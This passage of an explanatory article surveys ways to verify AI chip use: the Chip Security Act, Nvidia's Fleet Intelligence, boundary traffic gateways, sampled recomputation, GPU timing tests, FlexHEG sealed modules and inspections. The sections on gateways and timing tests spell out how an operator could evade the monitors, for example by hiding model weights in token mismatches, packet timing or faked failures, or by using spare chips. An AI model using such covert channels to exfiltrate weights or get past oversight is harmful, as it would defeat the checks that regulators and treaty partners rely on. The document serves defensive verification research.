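The reporting duty may prove more important than the choice of mechanism. Companies would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism still could not confirm, after a reasonable time for repairs, that a chip had not been diverted. BIS would then learn about missing reports as well as failed ones. The length of a "reasonable time" would matter a great deal, since a smuggler could ship a chip abroad while claiming to repair it.

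Commerce could decide that Fleet Intelligence satisfies the Act. Under the March text, the mechanism must, as far as practicable, enable "reliable verification" of whether someone has diverted a chip. Zones that customers fill in themselves would not meet this standard, so Nvidia would probably have to show that it has a stronger location check or rely on its site visits.

### Objections from the chip industry

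In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the Act's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America reported that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the requirements. Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes the claim of infeasibility harder to defend, though it is still unclear how well the service can verify location.

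The timetable was a better reason for concern, because major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years and the original bill allowed only 180 days. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute, replied that Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary key, and IAPS estimated that a system could be ready in as little as six months. The one-year deadline in the March text should be enough for a software update, but not for new hardware.

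Companies also fear losing foreign customers to rivals such as Huawei, and China's authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's processors. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, responds in its paper *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or geofencing, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. It adds that sites without an internet connection could use inspections instead.

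These limits should reassure a customer who fears that Washington could switch off its data centre, but they will do less for one who objects to reporting at all. Such a customer could decline to install Fleet Intelligence when it was optional. Neoclouds outside the United States will no longer have that choice.

### The remote access rules

A chip's location does not establish whether its owner is complying with the November 2026 remote access rules, which are meant to stop restricted companies from renting chips in third countries. According to Martin, the rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Nvidia says it is applying the rules worldwide and wants Congress to give them a firmer basis in law.

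Fleet Intelligence can show that a GPU in Malaysia is genuine and busy, but not who is renting it. A hospital and a Chinese AI developer that rents through an intermediary could produce the same records. To tell them apart, BIS would need rental contracts, payment records and checks on who owns the customer.

The licences give BIS some of the leverage that regulators usually lack. BIS could require applicants to use Fleet Intelligence and refuse further licences to a company that stopped reporting. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server supplier with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would readily adopt the service if that helped customers get approval. He also worried that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region" and said they had added time-consuming checks for honest customers who had already passed screening.

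This leverage works only on companies that want more chips. A shell company that plans to buy once and disappear has no future licence to lose. Foster intends to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. The government could then act against chips it had already allowed abroad, but foreign customers would have much more reason to fear a kill switch.

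## Verification methods that rely less on the operator

A regulator that relies on attestation depends on hardware in the operator's possession, even when Nvidia checks the reports. Researchers have proposed several other ways to check a data centre, each of which avoids an assumption that Google can safely make about its own fleet.

| Method | Assumption it does without | Adversary it suits |
|---|---|---|
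| Recording traffic at the edge of the data centre | The servers report honestly on themselves | A state or large AI company, once somebody has built and tested the equipment |
| Recomputing a sample of jobs | Knowing which software a server loaded is enough | The same |
| Timing and memory tests | The chip's keys and firmware are sound | A dishonest company with no spare chips |
| Sealed modules around the chips | Guards keep attackers away from the hardware | Smugglers and dishonest companies at first, perhaps states later |
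| Physical inspection | The inventory and repair records are accurate | Any of them, at a high cost in labour |

### Recording traffic at the edge of a data centre

An operator gains little from a secret training run if it cannot get the trained model out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) therefore proposes a gateway on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The gateway hashes all the traffic and sends the regulator only the hashes, while the operator stores the traffic itself. The regulator can later pick any hash, and the operator must produce the matching traffic and show which declared job it came from.

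Neither side trusts the other to supply the gateway's processors, because the regulator's might leak the operator's secrets and the operator's might skip some of the traffic. The design therefore lets each side monitor the other's equipment through passive optical splitters, which have no electronics that anyone could reprogram. In the simplest kind, two glass fibres are fused so that light travelling in one is split between both.

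A chatbot's reply would pass through the gateway as follows:

1. Before the reply arrives, the operator's device and the regulator's device each choose random numbers. Each commits to its choice before either reveals it, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side controls the result.
2. The reply arrives from the servers in small units called packets. The gateway uses the shared random numbers to overwrite parts of each packet's header that the operator could otherwise choose freely.
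3. The gateway holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
4. A processor that the regulator trusts hashes the packets' contents in groups of an agreed size.
5. The hashes leave on a separate fibre. A splitter gives the operator a copy, so it can confirm that the regulator received only the correct hashes.

Overwriting packet headers and sending packets on a fixed schedule stop the operator from hiding messages in ordinary traffic. A server that opens a connection typically picks one of about 28,000 port numbers, and that choice could carry almost 15 bits of information. The gaps between packets could also carry a message.

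Nobody has built the gateway, but Cankaya and colleagues ran a simulation in Python that handled about 39 megabits per second. They estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs answering customers would send about 40 gigabytes (320 gigabits) per second, roughly 8,000 times as much. Speed is probably not the main obstacle, because other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at 100 gigabits per second, and stock exchanges already record their traffic with similar equipment. The complete design still needs testing, especially by people trying to defeat it.

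Storage looks affordable. In the worst case, the operator would have to keep about 1.26 billion gigabytes a year, on disks costing about €22.5 million. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

They also estimate how much an operator could still smuggle out through the gateway:

| Hiding place | Estimated capacity |
|---|---|
| Small variations in the AI model's answers | 40 megabits per second from 200,000 GPUs |
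| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | Up to 1.9 kilobits per second on one link, and less if the gateway fixes the number for each connection |
| Faked hardware failures that cut answers short | About 1 kilobit per day from 200,000 GPUs |

The first of these is a serious weakness. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. When an inspector reruns a job, small rounding differences can change which token the model picks, so the inspector has to tolerate some mismatches. An operator could choose those mismatches to spell out a message, at about 0.1 bits per token. If 200,000 GPUs each produced 2,000 tokens per second, the total would be

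200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

enough to send out a model of one terabyte in about 2.3 days. This assumes that every GPU is fully busy and that the operator controls all the answers, but even a hundredth of that rate would move the model in under eight months.

The gateway also has to be the only way for data to leave. An operator might send data by radio or through the power lines, so both sides would have to guard and monitor the building. Some secret work also needs almost no bandwidth. A hidden model might spend a month on a weapon design or a military plan and produce a few pages of text. Boundary recording is therefore better at stopping an operator from sending a large model out than at stopping the operator from using one inside.

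### Recomputing a random sample of the work

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya about agreements between rival states, combines such gateways with a way to check what the recorded traffic means. Google's boot measurements identify the software on a server, while this system reruns some of the server's jobs to check whether they were what the operator declared.

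The checks would take place in a sealed room inside the operator's data centre:

1. The regulator picks some of the recorded hashes at random and sends its choice into the room over a one-way link.
2. The operator supplies the matching traffic, the AI model and the settings it used.
3. Three small clusters each check the traffic against the hashes. The operator trusts one of the clusters, the regulator trusts another, and a third party supplies the last.
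4. Each cluster reruns the job and compares the output with the record. It also checks the job against the rules, for example by confirming that the model is on an approved list.
5. If all three agree, the room releases a short result. By default, this is only the list of hashes that passed.

An operator fails outright if it cannot produce traffic that matches a chosen hash. If the rerun gives a different output, the two sides have to investigate. If the clusters disagree with one another, no data leaves the room.

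As with chip inspections, the number of jobs to rerun does not grow with the size of the data centre. Cankaya suggests the room might need only three racks of servers. The confirmed jobs also show how much of the GPUs' time is accounted for, which helps reveal undeclared work.

Rerunning an AI model requires fast chips, and a state may not be able to make fast chips that it fully trusts. Cankaya proposes letting an ordinary AI chip do the calculation under the control of a much simpler device. The device gives the chip the job's inputs but withholds the output that the operator claimed, then compares the chip's output with the claimed one itself. Because a corrupted chip cannot copy the claimed output, the only practical way for it to produce a match is to do the calculation correctly.

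The rerun must also reproduce rounding errors. Computers round after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. GPUs group additions differently depending on the chip, the software and how many requests they process together.

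Cankaya proposes that operators record these details so that computers in the sealed room can repeat the additions in the same order. Of these details, only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment. Cankaya has demonstrated exact reproduction in software for Qwen3 4B, a small language model, but the program is not yet efficient. If exact reruns worked at scale, they would also close the largest leak in the gateway.

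*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) takes the easier approach of accepting results that are numerically close. Its system lets a customer check a company that fine-tunes and runs a model on the customer's behalf. The company hashes blocks of the work, and the customer reruns some of them in isolated environments. This needs no special hardware or changes to existing software. A customer who only wants to know whether the company did the work can safely ignore tiny rounding differences, but a regulator can't if the operator might be using them to send out a secret model.

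Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the sealed room, because the regulator's equipment would never handle the operator's data. They are slow to produce, but proving only a random sample of the work makes this less of a problem. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, 300 sampled passes would take about 67 GPU-hours, which any large operator could spare. But leading models are much larger, and nobody has yet included exact rounding in such a proof.

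The rest of the system is also unproven. Researchers do not know what traffic normally leaves an AI data centre or how much of it an operator could explain. Training is harder to cover than chatbot replies because the chips in a training run constantly exchange large amounts of data, so the gateways would have to surround the whole cluster or record links that carry far more traffic. This is a major gap because many proposed treaties aim to limit training.

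The regulator would still have to trust the guards and sensors around the building, and the operator would have to trust that the sealed room leaks nothing. This much effort makes sense for a treaty between rivals but would be excessive for a firm that has merely lost track of its servers.

### Timing and memory tests for GPUs

Boundary recording requires new equipment in the operator's building. The timed GPU tasks that Monfared and colleagues studied do not, and they allow for an operator that has corrupted both the GPU and its host computer. The researchers tried four kinds of task:

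| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hash search | Find an input whose hash is below a set value | On an Nvidia T4, a language model using about 9 GB of memory delayed the answers more than one using about 2 GB |
| Repeated squaring | Complete a chain of calculations in which each step needs the last result | On a T4, answer times were much more predictable than in the hash search, and rose when other work used the same circuits |
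| Matrix multiplication | Multiply matrices with 32,768 rows and columns | On an H100, larger language models caused longer delays |
| Memory | Answer a question about 60 GB of random data stored on the GPU | On an H100, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer if the data was in the host computer's memory instead |

In the memory test, the regulator fills part of the GPU's memory with incompressible random data. At an unpredictable moment, the regulator sends a nonce (a new random number), which the GPU must hash together with the data. Each step of the calculation determines which piece of data the GPU needs next, so the operator cannot fetch the pieces in advance. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a hidden model, the answer arrives late.

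Monfared and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-72B, a language model too large to fit on the GPU alongside the test data. Some of the data spilled into the host computer's memory, causing a clearly visible delay.

The memory test had almost no effect on power use or on the speed of a model that fitted in memory beside the test data. The other three tests ran continuously and noticeably slowed the model. But the memory test would take up three-quarters of a standard H100's 80 GB, even when the operator is honest, so it makes most sense for GPUs that the operator has declared idle. Cankaya suggests filling a machine's entire memory with random data, which would also erase any model hidden there. This would take tens of minutes for working memory and hours for solid-state drives.

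The results show that the tests respond to other work on the GPU, but not how reliable the tests would be in practice. Monfared and colleagues set no threshold for a suspicious delay and did not measure how often the tests would wrongly flag an honest operator or miss a dishonest one.

An operator with spare chips could also have one of them answer the tests. Monfared and colleagues add a check that can distinguish GPU models, but accept that an identical GPU could pass. A regulator would therefore need to combine the tests with location checks or fingerprints of individual chips. A timing device close to the server might help, because a server can read its own memory in about 0.1 microseconds but needs one or two microseconds to reach another server's. According to Cankaya, nobody has demonstrated this over a network.

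For now, the tests could give a national regulator leads about a company whose chips it has already counted. They would be of little use against a state with a hidden stock of identical GPUs.

### Sealed modules around AI chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing the AI chip and its memory inside a tamper-proof enclosure to keep out physical attacks, such as those on the memory bus in 2025. The enclosure would also contain a second chip, called the guarantee processor, that monitors what the AI chip does. Under this proposal, known as FlexHEG, the protection would stay with each chip rather than depend on guarded buildings, as Google's does.

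A group of FlexHEG modules could check whether a training run stayed below a limit on operations without revealing the exact number to the regulator. Each guarantee processor would count its chip's operations and send the encrypted total to another module. That module would add the totals and sign a statement that the run had stayed below the limit.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two ways for an enclosure to protect the chips. It can be hard to open without leaving damage an inspector would notice, or it can make the module's secrets unusable if someone tampers with it. In one design of the second kind, the module derives its encryption key from physical measurements of the enclosure. Drilling a hole changes the measurements, so the module can no longer derive the key. This works even if the attacker switches off the power first.

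Rival states would each worry that the other had built a secret weakness into the module. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) keeps the guarantee processor and the enclosure separate, partly so that different parties can make them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest using two guarantee processors, one from each side, and locking the module if their outputs differ. Each side could also make an enclosure, with one placed inside the other.

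The two sides would have to oversee production as well. Aarne and Petrie propose taking apart one in every thousand finished modules, chosen at random. If someone slipped in a batch of 1,000 compromised modules, inspectors would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). For a batch of 100, the chance would be only about 10%. This protects reasonably well against a large secret training run, which needs many chips, but poorly against the theft of a model, which might need only one compromised module.

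Ansari reports that nobody had fabricated a FlexHEG or tested one against physical attack by April 2026. FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible but think strong physical security could take several years. Published work also gives no figure for how much a guarantee processor would slow down an AI chip by handling all its incoming and outgoing data.

Early versions of the modules may be less secure, but they could still deter smugglers, who would have to open thousands of them without destroying the keys. A state could afford better laboratories than smugglers could, so a treaty would need a mature design and inspectors at the factories.

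### Physical inspection and lessons from nuclear safeguards

Inspectors can compare an operator's records with the machines in its racks, but they also have to check the regulator's own equipment. A gateway or sealed room would sit in the operator's building for years, so the regulator would worry that the operator had tampered with it. The operator would worry that the regulator was using it to spy.

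Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem in confirming that an object was a warhead without learning its design. Cankaya describes two systems built for this. CIVET analysed radiation measurements with jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect, and showed the inspectors only a yes-or-no answer. TRIS used custom hardware that performed one specific operation on a compressed measurement.

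According to Cankaya, three decades of such research produced no mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely simple chips. The MIRI system therefore requires both sides to trust only simple components, such as optical splitters. An inspector can examine a splitter under a microscope, or replace it with a spare and take the original to a laboratory. For anything more complicated, each side brings its own equipment and the two sides compare results.

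Cankaya expects that inspectors would still need to continuously monitor everyone who enters the data centre, every device they touch, the cables and any suspicious radio signals. Inspectors would check other components at random. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that such visits cannot be completely thorough because inspectors cannot examine the inside of every chip.

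Ansari argues that verifiers should follow the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard of making tampering leave evidence, instead of trying to make it impossible. The comparison is limited because AI chips, unlike nuclear material, don't give off radiation that detectors can pick up at a border. The agency also works with the consent of the states it inspects, so an AI inspectorate modelled on it could not force its way into a data centre.

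People who work in a data centre may notice what inspectors miss. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. These three need much less preparation than new hardware. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are, so these methods are more promising against a large company than against a small, carefully chosen team working for a state.

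### Ansari's ratings of 20 hardware mechanisms

Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware and rated how far each was from practical use in April 2026. Seven monitor the hardware's use, six verify claims about it and seven enforce rules. Some mechanisms have more than one rating because a basic version is ready before a secure one.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, rough estimates from power use, physical inspection, export controls |
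| Near term | Chip registries, software-based location checks, commercial remote attestation |
| Needs research and development | Operation counters built into chips, proofs of training, FlexHEG, attestation that resists a hostile state |
| Speculative | Training runs that several governments must approve cryptographically |

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms most needed for treaties are also the least mature. A national regulator can do much of what it needs to with billing records and checks on customers, because it can fine companies that lie. Rival states need evidence that does not depend on a company's honesty, and most of the tools that could supply it are in the last two rows.

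Physical inspection and power monitoring are exceptions, since Ansari considers both important for treaties and at least basic forms of both are available today. The list omits recording a data centre's traffic at its boundary, which could be added to existing chips. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, so secret government projects may be further along.

Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to come into widespread use. Regulators may not have much longer than that. They can require new features in AI chips because only a few companies can make the chips, and in Ansari's scenarios that advantage fades between about 2032 and 2036.

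### Whether to start with commercial attestation

One could argue that regulators should improve the attestation that chip makers already sell instead of waiting for something better. Customers pay for these features anyway, and the features are improving. Ansari describes confidential computing on GPUs as unable to protect work spread across several chips, a serious limitation for training. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced at CES 2026, extends confidential computing to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and the connections between them. This is a considerable advance, although a large training run uses many such racks.

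Waiting for a stronger design also lets more violations go undetected in the meantime. Suppose improved attestation would catch 30% of violations starting this year, and a stronger design would catch 90% but not be ready until year eight. If ten violations occurred each year for ten years, attestation alone would catch 30 and the stronger design alone would catch 27. Using attestation for seven years and then switching would catch 48.

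The argument depends on an invented figure, 30%, which could be realistic or even too low for careless firms and ordinary smugglers. Ansari similarly argues that, with dishonest companies, the protection does not have to be perfect if breaking it costs more than obeying the rules.

The figure could be close to zero against a state that can order its chip maker to certify false keys. False passes would then do harm, because the other side would limit its own AI development, believing that its rival was doing the same. Aarne and Petrie also warn that chip makers design their security for lower stakes and often cut back on testing to release new products before their competitors.

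Even so, Aarne and Petrie expect that an international body would start with an interim standard based on existing technology. This is sensible if the standard is combined with inspections and neither side treats passing it as proof of compliance.

Boundary recording, one of the stronger methods, may not be years away, because it does not require new AI chips. Cankaya and colleagues say a small team of engineers could build a first demonstration in a few months, using one AI server, a gateway and a verification server. Until someone has built such a system and tested it against attacks, a national regulator has good reason to start with commercial attestation, while rival states would have to rely mainly on inspectors, informants and intelligence agencies.
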